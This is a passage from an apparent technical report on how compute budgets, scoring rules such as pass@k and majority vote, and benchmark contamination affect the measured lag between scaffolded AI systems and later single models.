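| Thinking-token cap | Single run | Best scaffold | Single run's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) | −8.0 points |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) | +3.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) | +1.8 |
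| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) | +0.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (roles) | +0.3 |

The scaffolds won clearly only at 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say no system produced useful reasoning. The cap also excludes prompts and final answers, so a scaffold that made several calls could write more uncounted text. From 500 tokens upwards, the single run scored as well as the scaffolds or slightly better. It also used far fewer thinking tokens, since the caps set only a maximum. This strengthens the result, because the scaffolds showed no gain even with more thinking tokens.

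Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is a likely exception to the average result. Debate led the ordinary single run by 3 to 5 points at every cap from 500 tokens up. Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good, though Tran and Kiela treat such systems as equal. Gemini may have stopped thinking too soon in the ordinary run. Debate's lead shrank to between 0 and 3 points when the single run's prompt included an instruction to consider ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering.

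Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single run to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has in front of it, and M the messages that agents compute from C and pass on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising evidence can lose information about the answer but can't create any. The inequality describes an ideal reader, though, and a real model may use a short, well-organised summary better than a long and confusing original.

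Tran and Kiela tested that possibility by corrupting the input. They capped Qwen3 at 1,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue and replaced a random share of the input tokens with either a blank marker or random words. The single run was ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, the two systems were close at 50%, and the sequential scaffold was ahead at 70%. Neither deleting tokens nor adding irrelevant sentences gave the scaffold a lasting lead. Multi-agent systems can therefore win at equal compute when the input is so corrupted that a single run can no longer pick out the relevant information, though the evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

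### A lag of zero

If a single model from the same generation matches a scaffold at equal compute, the scaffold gave it nothing to absorb. The approximation for the lag should therefore include the budget. If Δ(B) is the scaffold's advantage when both sides may use budget B, then

L ≈ Δ(B)/s

when Δ(B) is positive, and L = 0 otherwise. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the average results in the table give a lag of zero.

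Unequal budgets can make a lag of zero look like several months. Debate scored 42.0% with a cap of 5,000 tokens, while the single run scored 39.0% with a cap of 500. If single models improved by one point a month, the 3-point gap would suggest a lag of three months. But the same single models averaged 42.1% with a cap of 2,000 tokens, less than half of debate's cap, so no better model was needed to match debate's score.

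A lag of zero requires a model that can use a larger budget in one run. The small models that Choi and colleagues tested were not trained for long reasoning, so allowing them 47 times as many tokens would probably not have raised the score of a single answer much. For a scaffold built on such a model, the equal-compute lag lasts until a developer releases a model that can reason for longer and benefit from it. o1-preview matters in the medical comparison partly because it could do this.

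The PACE rule also helps determine when a single model has matched the scaffold. If a new model reaches the scaffold's score with no more compute than the scaffold used, the lag has ended. If it falls short with less compute, the lag is censored, because the model might have matched the score with as much compute as the scaffold. We can conclude that the lag continues only if the model falls short with at least as much compute.

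### More tokens can look like a year of progress

Agent tasks have much larger budgets, and changing those budgets has much larger effects. AISI's cyber tests measure a model's *80% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with each task capped at 2.5 million tokens.

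AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when researchers raised the cap to 50 million. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings, and at 4.7 months per doubling,

4.7 × log₂(14/2) ≈ 13 months

An analyst who gave a scaffolded agent 50 million tokens but single models only 2.5 million could therefore report a lag of about a year even if the scaffold contributed nothing.

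The 13-month figure is approximate. The longest task in the suite used to estimate horizons takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The pace of progress also depends on the token cap. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons also double 60% faster, the 2.8 doublings take about 8 months. AISI also reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend, which would shorten the time further if the faster pace lasts.

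A fixed token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a human needs, across both its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one would take billions. No model completed one simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap hides more of the progress that would close a lag.

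The effect of a larger token budget varies with the task. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The tokens can go towards one longer attempt or several separate ones, but a single model can only use them for the longer attempt.

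### A harness that is mostly faster

Time limits can have the same effect as token caps. Terminal-Bench gives agents a fixed period for each command-line task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 faulty tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and the benchmark's baseline agent, Terminus-2. Codex scored about 20 percentage points higher at the standard time limit.

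The team then extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, and most of the gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. At the standard limit, Terminus-2 had often been working towards a solution when time ran out. Over half of all failed attempts by the agents in the study ended that way.

Codex's advantage is therefore mostly speed, which matters to a programmer waiting for a result. Measured by elapsed time, a model in Terminus-2 still has a gap to close. Without a tight time limit, the lag behind Codex would be close to zero for GPT-5.4, since it solves nearly as many tasks in Terminus-2, the plainer harness. The experiment doesn't show that the two harnesses perform equally well at the same cost, because a longer attempt may also use more tokens.

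This result casts doubt on other harness comparisons made under a time limit. Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between the best and worst harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which may also partly reflect differences in speed. Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit for only some of the agents, so they can't say how much of the gap speed explains. Speed also depends on how busy the model provider's servers are, which makes a time limit hard to reproduce months later, when a new model is compared with an old scaffold.

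### Models trained to fit a budget

A later model can be better than its predecessor at one budget and worse at another. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to solve mathematics problems. Developers usually cap response length during this kind of training to save computation, and a response that reaches the cap without an answer receives no reward. *Budget Internalization* examined how the cap affects a model that is later given a larger budget.

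One study trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 4,000 tokens and tested it on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when the test limit was 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000. At the higher limit, the original wrote about 27,000 tokens a problem on average, while the trained model stopped after about 5,000.

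The team published a full set of scores for one run with a training cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens allowed at test time | Original model | Model trained with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

If a scaffold had scored 55% on these problems, the trained model would have caught up with it at 16,000 tokens, but the original model would not. If the scaffold had scored 60%, the original model would pass it at 32,000 tokens, while the trained model would fall short at every budget tested. With sixty problems, the trained model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so either result could have come out differently. However, the trained model leads at 8,000 tokens and the original leads at 64,000, and that reversal is far too large to be noise.

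The original model scores poorly at small budgets partly because it runs out of tokens before giving an answer. At 4,000 tokens, it ran out on every AIME problem. When the researchers cut its reasoning short and made it answer, its AIME score rose by 8.9 points, which left most of the trained model's advantage intact. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same step raised the original model's score by 56.2 points. A model can therefore score low at a small budget because it hasn't learned when to stop, even though it could already have given the right answer.

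Making the trained model continue past its usual stopping point did not raise its AIME score at 64,000 tokens. Training had changed how the model reasoned, and a larger allowance at test time could not reverse that. The loss was smaller on GPQA and a programming benchmark, at about 9 points each. Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same pattern in two other small models, but companies may train their largest models with much higher caps. An analyst should test the new model at several budgets, including the one the scaffold used, before deciding whether it has caught up.

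### Counting the cost of training

So far the budgets have covered only the computation used to answer questions. Teaching a single model to do what a scaffold does also takes computation, which the developer pays for once. *Break-even* is the number of questions at which the savings on each answer have repaid that cost:

N* = C(training) / [c(scaffold) − c(single)]

Here C is the one-off compute and each c is the compute for one answer. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula for a case without training, where C covers collecting demonstrations from a larger model.

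Luo and colleagues, who trained single models on transcripts of debates, report costs that can go into the formula. Their most elaborate method took eight H100 processors about 20 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. That comes to 160 processor-hours, or 576,000 processor-seconds. Suppose one answer from the trained model takes 0.2 processor-seconds and a debate costs as much as 26 answers, or 5.2 seconds. Each question then saves 5 seconds, so

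N* = 576,000 / 5 = 115,200 questions

A popular service might handle that many questions in a day, while a research team running a benchmark of 1,000 questions would do better to keep the scaffold. The simplest method, which trains the model directly to imitate the reasoning, took one processor about six hours, so on the same assumptions it breaks even after 4,320 questions.

These figures leave out the compute used to generate the debates. All the methods need this compute, and including it would raise the break-even point. The formula also assumes that the trained model is as good as the scaffold. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.8% over the untrained single model, which left the trained models performing slightly worse than the debate.

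The break-even point also depends on the baseline. If a vote of five answers does as well as the debate, as Choi and colleagues found on average, a developer who wants to save money would compare the trained model with the vote. The saving then falls to four answers, or 0.8 seconds, per question, and the break-even point rises to 720,000 questions. If the untrained model can already match the scaffold by reasoning for longer in one run, training saves only the compute used for the extra reasoning.

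Developing a scaffold also takes a one-off amount of compute. Builders often try many designs and publish the best, so this amount includes the unsuccessful trials. Trying many designs also raises the risk of a false gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search among 20 designs, none of which had any real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% under a procedure that accounted for it.

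No one can say how much of a new general-purpose model's training cost went toward matching a particular scaffold, because the developer spent the money on thousands of abilities at once. Every user also shares that cost. Matching the scaffold would look far too expensive if the whole training cost were assigned to one benchmark, and free if none of it were. A practical approach is to date the match by the compute used per answer, and to report the training cost separately whenever a developer trained the model specifically to replace a scaffold.

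## Is a single answer being compared with a vote or a selection from many?

Researchers can give two systems the same budget and still score them by different rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME when every answer counted separately, and 86.7% when only the most common of 64 answers to each problem counted. The scoring rule alone accounts for this 15.7-point difference, which is larger than the 10.4 points that SWE-agent added to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

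### Four ways to score repeated answers

The 71.0% is a *pass@1* score, the expected share of problems that one attempt solves. One run on a short exam measures it poorly. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 64 runs of a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The third run scored 56.7%, the seventh scored 80.0%, and the average of all 64 was 69.2%. If a developer published only the seventh run, the model would appear to pass a 75% threshold that it usually misses.

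DeepSeek averages pass@1 over 64 attempts at each AIME problem. This is not a vote, because every wrong answer still lowers the score. The number of attempts can differ even within one report. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models accessed through a company's API. Extra samples make the estimate steadier but don't raise its expected value.

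*pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only wrong answers. For each problem, then,

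pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. With ten samples, three of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary average.

Chen and colleagues show that the formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k when c/n is only an estimate of the chance of success. It would be exact if c/n were the true probability. In the earlier example of a model that solves each task 30% of the time, the true pass@5 is 83.2%. Over many batches of ten samples, their estimator averages 83.2%, while this formula averages 76.0%.

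Medprompt used a *majority vote* of k answers, which reports label maj@k or cons@k. Voting works when the answers are numbers or letters, which either match or don't. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting on code requires running the programs and comparing their outputs.

*Best-of-k* uses a selector, such as a set of tests or another model, to pick one answer from k. Picking at random would score the same as pass@1, and a perfect selector would score the same as pass@k. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 Python problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of them. Choosing the sample with the highest average probability per token from 100 raised the score to 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples was correct. Selecting by probability therefore gained 6.8 of the 39.8 points that a perfect selector would have gained,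 or about 17%.

The best sampling settings also depend on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of a hundred samples has to succeed. A pass@1 score taken from samples meant for pass@100 may understate what the model can do in one attempt, which would make it seem that single answers will take longer to match the many-sample score than they really will.

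### Where a vote succeeds and where it fails

Suppose a model solves problem A 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. In 64 samples, the correct answer gets about 26 votes and the most common wrong answers get about three each. The vote picks a wrong answer less than once in 10,000 tries.

On problem B, the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. In 64 samples, the correct answer gets about six votes and the wrong one about 19, so the vote picks the correct answer only about three times in a thousand. But the chance that at least one of the 64 samples is correct is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%.

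| Scoring rule | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Majority vote of 64 | nearly 100% | 0.3% | 50% |
| pass@64 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most common one. A vote can't help on the other problems, however many samples it includes, but a selector that recognised correct answers could, since the 64 samples almost certainly include them.

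When measuring the lag, these are three different thresholds, even though they come from the same model on the same day. A later model that solves each problem 55% of the time has caught up with the vote, but it would have to be nearly perfect to match pass@64.

### How reporting rules have moved the dates

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outscore human experts on MMLU. The benchmark's creators had estimated expert performance at 89.8%, and *Gemini* (2023), the technical report, gives the model's score as 90.04%. To get that score, the model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the system used that answer. Otherwise it used a single greedy answer with no written reasoning. This procedure is a scaffold. With only one answer per question, the model scored 83.7%.

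The ranking of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 depends on which rule one uses, and so does the ranking of R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1.

| Benchmark | Rule | Newer model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | one answer, after five examples | Gemini Ultra, 83.7% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| MMLU | 32 samples | Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | GPT-4, 87.3% |
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | R1-Zero, 71.0% | o1 (September 2024), 74.4% |
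| AIME 2024 | vote of 64 | R1-Zero, 86.7% | o1 (September 2024), 83.3% |

Gemini's gain of 6.3 points combines the effects of writing out its reasoning and sampling 32 times, so voting alone may account for little of it. Still, a single model without a vote reached the human expert level up to a year later than Google's announcement suggested. DeepSeek's paper lists MMLU scores without a vote for several later models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all fell short of the experts' 89.8%, and the December 2024 version of o1 passed it with 91.8%. Gemini's lead over the experts was also only 0.24 points, about one standard error on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

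On AIME, R1-Zero and o1 differ by about one problem out of 30, whether they are scored on single answers or by vote. DeepSeek labelled its scores clearly, but later sources sometimes left the labels out. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of medical uses, gives 86.7% as the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, but that is the vote score of an earlier model, R1-Zero. R1 scored 79.8% with single answers.

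Whether o1 had been matched by January 2025 also depends on the choice of rule. The December version scored 79.2%, beating the September version's single-answer score of 74.4%. Neither the December version nor R1 reached the 83.3% that the September version had scored with a vote, so the lag behind the vote had not ended after four months.

xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 turned the same question into a public dispute. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?*, a TechCrunch article from that month, describes a chart in which two versions of Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. The Grok scores included votes of 64 answers, and OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out the equivalent vote for o3-mini-high. With one answer each, both versions of Grok scored lower than o3-mini-high. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared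 only OpenAI's own models. Anyone who dated xAI's overtaking of o3-mini-high from the chart would have recorded an event that the single-answer scores don't support.

Some 2026 reports label every row of results with its metric. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) covers a base model, one not yet trained to be an assistant. It reports pass@32 on AIME 2026, pass@8 on a set of olympiad problems, and both pass@1 and pass@8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The 96.7% on AIME is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct, so it shouldn't be compared directly with another model's pass@1.

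On LiveCodeBench, AliceAI led a Qwen base model by 8.5 points at pass@1 (60.4% to 51.9%) but by only 0.8 points at pass@8 (82.9% to 82.1%). Most of its pass@1 advantage came from more reliably solving problems that Qwen could also solve within eight tries.

### o1-ioi and o3

Probably the best-known case of a model overtaking a hand-built selection system involves OpenAI's o1-ioi. In September 2024, OpenAI ran o1-ioi on the six problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, under the contestants' time limits. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

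*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems. For each subtask, the resulting model wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. The system then ran every candidate on 256 test inputs and grouped candidates whose outputs were identical.

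The system then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI tuned the penalties on previous years' contests. The system submitted programs from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. Once it had solved a subtask, it used the solution to rule out candidates for harder subtasks.

| System at IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
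|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selection system | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, longest-reasoning samples | 50 | 395.64 |

The selection system scored 213 points, which placed it at the 49th percentile of contestants. That was 57 points more than 50 random submissions scored, or 28% of the difference between 50 random submissions and 10,000. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored slightly above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

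OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, which had appeared after the model's training cut-off. This time OpenAI didn't split the problems into subtasks or group the programs. It drew 1,024 samples for each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, so o3's 395.64 points aren't a pass@1 score. By this report's definitions, that is still a scaffolded system, although a much simpler one. The result shows that o3 no longer needed the hand-built selection system, but the paper doesn't report how o3 does with one answer per problem.

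The paper also simulates contests on Codeforces, a competition website that rates its users on a scale like the one used in chess. There, o1 was rated 1673, and o1-ioi, with its extra training, reached 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi to 2092, and the full selection system raised it to 2214. Selection therefore added 407 points, compared with 134 from training. An early version of o3 reached 2724, which on a standard chess-style scale gives it about a 95% chance of finishing above the full o1-ioi system.

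That rating isn't a pass@1 score either, because the simulation allowed ten submissions per problem. For o3, a learned scoring function chose them from 1,162 samples. The appendix lists how many samples were correct on each of the 102 problems, and their total shows how much the selection mattered.

| Rule applied to o3's samples | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample (expected) | 46 |
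| Ten random samples (expected) | 62 |
| Ten samples chosen by the scoring function | 73 |
| At least one of 1,162 correct | 79 |

On one problem, only six of the 1,162 samples were correct. Ten random submissions would have included a correct one 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. A developer who used o3 once per problem would have solved about 27 fewer of these problems than the system that earned the 2724 rating.

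The lag depends on which o3 date one uses. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, published the paper in February 2025 and released the model on 16 April 2025. Those dates are about three and a half, five and seven months after the contest in September 2024. The December date suits only the Codeforces result, because the IOI score came from a later version of o3. The April date is too late for a fair comparison, since outsiders could never run o1-ioi. For the IOI result, the best estimate is a lag of at most five months between a complicated scaffold and a simple one. The paper gives only a lower bound for the lag to a single model.

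But requiring one submission would be too strict, because the contest allows 50. A single model in a minimal tool loop could submit a program, read its score and revise it in one continuous run. If it beat 213 points that way within 50 submissions, it would count as a match. OpenAI didn't report such a test.

An earlier comparison has the same weakness. AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces with its million-sample search. o1 reached the 89th percentile, according to OpenAI's paper, and its full version came out in December 2024, so the apparent lag is 12 months. o1 needed no such search, but both systems had ten submissions per problem. The two companies used different contests, so a four-point difference in percentile is weak evidence about which system was better.

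### Contest records still come from large samples

Single answers haven't replaced sampling among open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold called GenCluster around OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks at IOI 2025. GenCluster grouped them by output, much as o1-ioi had done, and took one program from each group. The model then compared these programs in pairs, with ten comparisons per program, and GenCluster drew the 50 submissions from the groups with the most wins.

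GenCluster scored 446.75, above the gold-medal line of 438.3. Choosing 50 programs at random scored 300.10, and ranking the groups by a form of majority vote scored 314.22. The vote added little because correct programs were rare on the hard subtasks, as on problem B. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, less than random choice. OpenAI used a similar rule for o3, so the rule may have contributed little to o3's score, although it could work differently for the two models.

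By September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues had tested ten open-weight models on the same contest with one sample per problem (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The best, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0% (about 396 points), and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% (about 244). After 11 months, none of the ten models had matched GenCluster's score with one sample per problem, but the study didn't include the strongest proprietary models.

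However, GenCluster used about 14.6 billion tokens, roughly 28,000 times as many as GLM-5.2 used for six answers. Because GLM-5.2 fell short on a much smaller budget, the lag is censored under the compute-matching rule.

Ficek and colleagues also built a scaffold, GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs per problem, submits ten varied ones and uses their scores to guide the next round. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, a small model that the team trained for programming contests, scored 291 with one sample and 468 with GenCorrect. The larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 with one sample and 502 with GenCorrect.

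GenCorrect needed at most 6,000 programs for the whole contest, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. Part of the difference comes from GenCorrect learning from the scores between rounds, while GenCluster used them only to decide what to skip. o3 also used far fewer samples than o1-ioi. In both cases, the later system kept the 50 submissions but chose them with a smaller search.

The team used more sampling when it was trying to set a record. During IOI 2026, a version of Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. That version ran on up to 760 processors and wrote 1,000 programs per problem in the last round. The standard version of GenCorrect scored between 495.0 and 545.8 in five later runs, with an average of 521.72, so the extra sampling may not have made much difference. The study doesn't report a single-sample score for IOI 2026.

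### Does training add ability or only consistency?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. The untrained model might already have been able to produce many of the correct answers, but only rarely on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models generally caught up and often overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

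A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

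The training method makes this outcome plausible. DeepSeek's algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none beats the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Ficek and colleagues used groups of 16 and suggest that groups with no correct answer are one reason reinforcement learning helped their small model only modestly. About 15% of groups that size contain a correct answer if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, and fewer than 2% do if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time.

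Some critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion object that, with enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer without being able to solve the problem. On a question with four options, 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right letter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a mathematics answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models stayed ahead of the original models even when many attempts were allowed. Other critics question whether the training was long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. On some of these tasks, it solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

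Later results from programming contests fit the view that training can add ability, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Training raised Nemotron-3-Nano's single-sample score at IOI 2025 from 130 to 291 and its score with 200 samples from 272 to 461. Reinforcement learning accounted for 11 of the 161 points gained with one sample, and the rest came from imitating a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues agree that imitation can teach a model to solve new problems.

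The o3 result is harder to explain by greater consistency alone. With 50 submissions, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so it must have earned points that o1-ioi missed even with almost no limit on submissions. But the comparison covers only six problems, and o3 also had newer training data and perhaps a different starting model.

A single model can match a scaffold in two ways. It can learn to reliably give the answers that the old system had to search for, which is absorption in the strict sense. Or it can learn to solve problems that the old model almost never solved, and so pass the old score without having absorbed the search. The old model's pass@k helps to separate the two. On the Codeforces problems, a successor that solved in one attempt everything o3 solved at least once would score 79 out of 102, compared with 46 for one attempt by o3. Solving any of the other 23 would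 suggest a new ability but not prove one, because o3 has a 79% chance of failing all 1,162 attempts at a problem it solves on average once in 5,000.

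## What does contamination do to the measured lag?

A model that solves problems its predecessors never solved may have learned something new, or it may have seen the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs on which Claude Sonnet 4 caught up with SWE-agent, includes one bug whose tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the problem description doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, while working on this bug, recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework that contains the bug.

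*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It can inflate the scaffolded system's score as well as the single model's, and the two errors change the measured lag in opposite directions.

### The direction and size of the error

Let c(single) be the points that contamination adds to the score of the single model that makes the match. Let c(scaffold) be the points added to the scaffolded system's score, including any gain from tuning the scaffold on the test questions. If single models really improve by s points a month, then

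measured lag = true lag + [c(scaffold) − c(single)]/s

If contamination adds 6 points to the single model's score only, and models gain 2 points a month, the single model appears to match the scaffold 3 months too early. If it adds 6 points to the scaffold's score only, the match appears 3 months too late. Equal inflation on both sides cancels out. Analysts see only the inflated scores, so if each new model is more contaminated than the last, they observe a rate of progress higher than the true rate, s. Dividing the inflation by the observed rate then understates the error in the lag.

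Contamination usually shortens the lag, because the single model comes later and has had longer to train on the public questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the training cut-off dates of 12 models with the release dates of 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a late enough cut-off that it could have seen the questions. Even if inflated scores rarely change rankings, as the paper's title states, they can still change the lag, because the lag depends on when a score crosses a fixed threshold.

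Later models also tend to be larger, and the same leak may inflate a larger model's scores more. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites research in which contamination inflated an 8-billion-parameter model's scores about 2.5 times as much as a 1-billion-parameter model's.

Published scaffold transcripts are another possible source of contamination. A developer who trains a model on them may teach it the scaffold's method, which is real absorption. But if the scaffold was working on the benchmark's problems, the transcripts also contain answers, and the score doesn't show whether the model learned the method or the answers.

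### Practice without the answers

A newer model may also have been trained on the type of question in the test, without having seen the test questions themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems.

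The team then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between older and newer models shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to a copy of each older model recreated a gap of roughly the original size. If scores rise 2 points a month, a 7-point advantage from practice would shorten a lag by three and a half months.

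Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this practice improper, and it isn't contamination in the strict sense. Whether to correct for it depends on what the lag is meant to measure. Medprompt showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers at test time. A later model trained on such questions would already have learned part of what Medprompt supplied. If it matched Medprompt's result, the match would be real for exam questions but weaker evidence about medical reasoning in general.

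### Memory in SWE-bench Verified

To find out how contaminated SWE-bench Verified was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original human fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model graded each reply, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer.

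All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a problem's ID.

These replies prove exposure, but they don't show how many points it added to scores. A better clue is OpenAI's report that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, they inflated its score by 6.2 points, and memory may also have helped with ordinary problems. But some of the 31 may have been good guesses about how programmers usually name things.

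Anthropic's models gained about 2.7 points a month on this benchmark in 2025. At that rate, 6.2 points of inflation equals 2.3 months of progress. The best score from any developer rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, or 1 point a month. At that rate, the same inflation equals about six months.

That correction doesn't apply to the three-month lag between SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, and both models came out more than a year later. The older model inside SWE-agent could therefore have memorized about as many fixes as Sonnet 4, in which case most of the error would cancel, but OpenAI didn't test either model.

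### Faulty questions are a separate problem

OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining faulty problems had other flaws.

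Nobody needs to have trained on the answers for such faults to affect a score. If a share f of the questions is impossible for every system, all scores shrink by the factor 1 − f. The scaffold's advantage Δ shrinks by that factor, and so does the monthly gain s. The lag is then

L ≈ (1 − f)Δ / (1 − f)s = Δ/s

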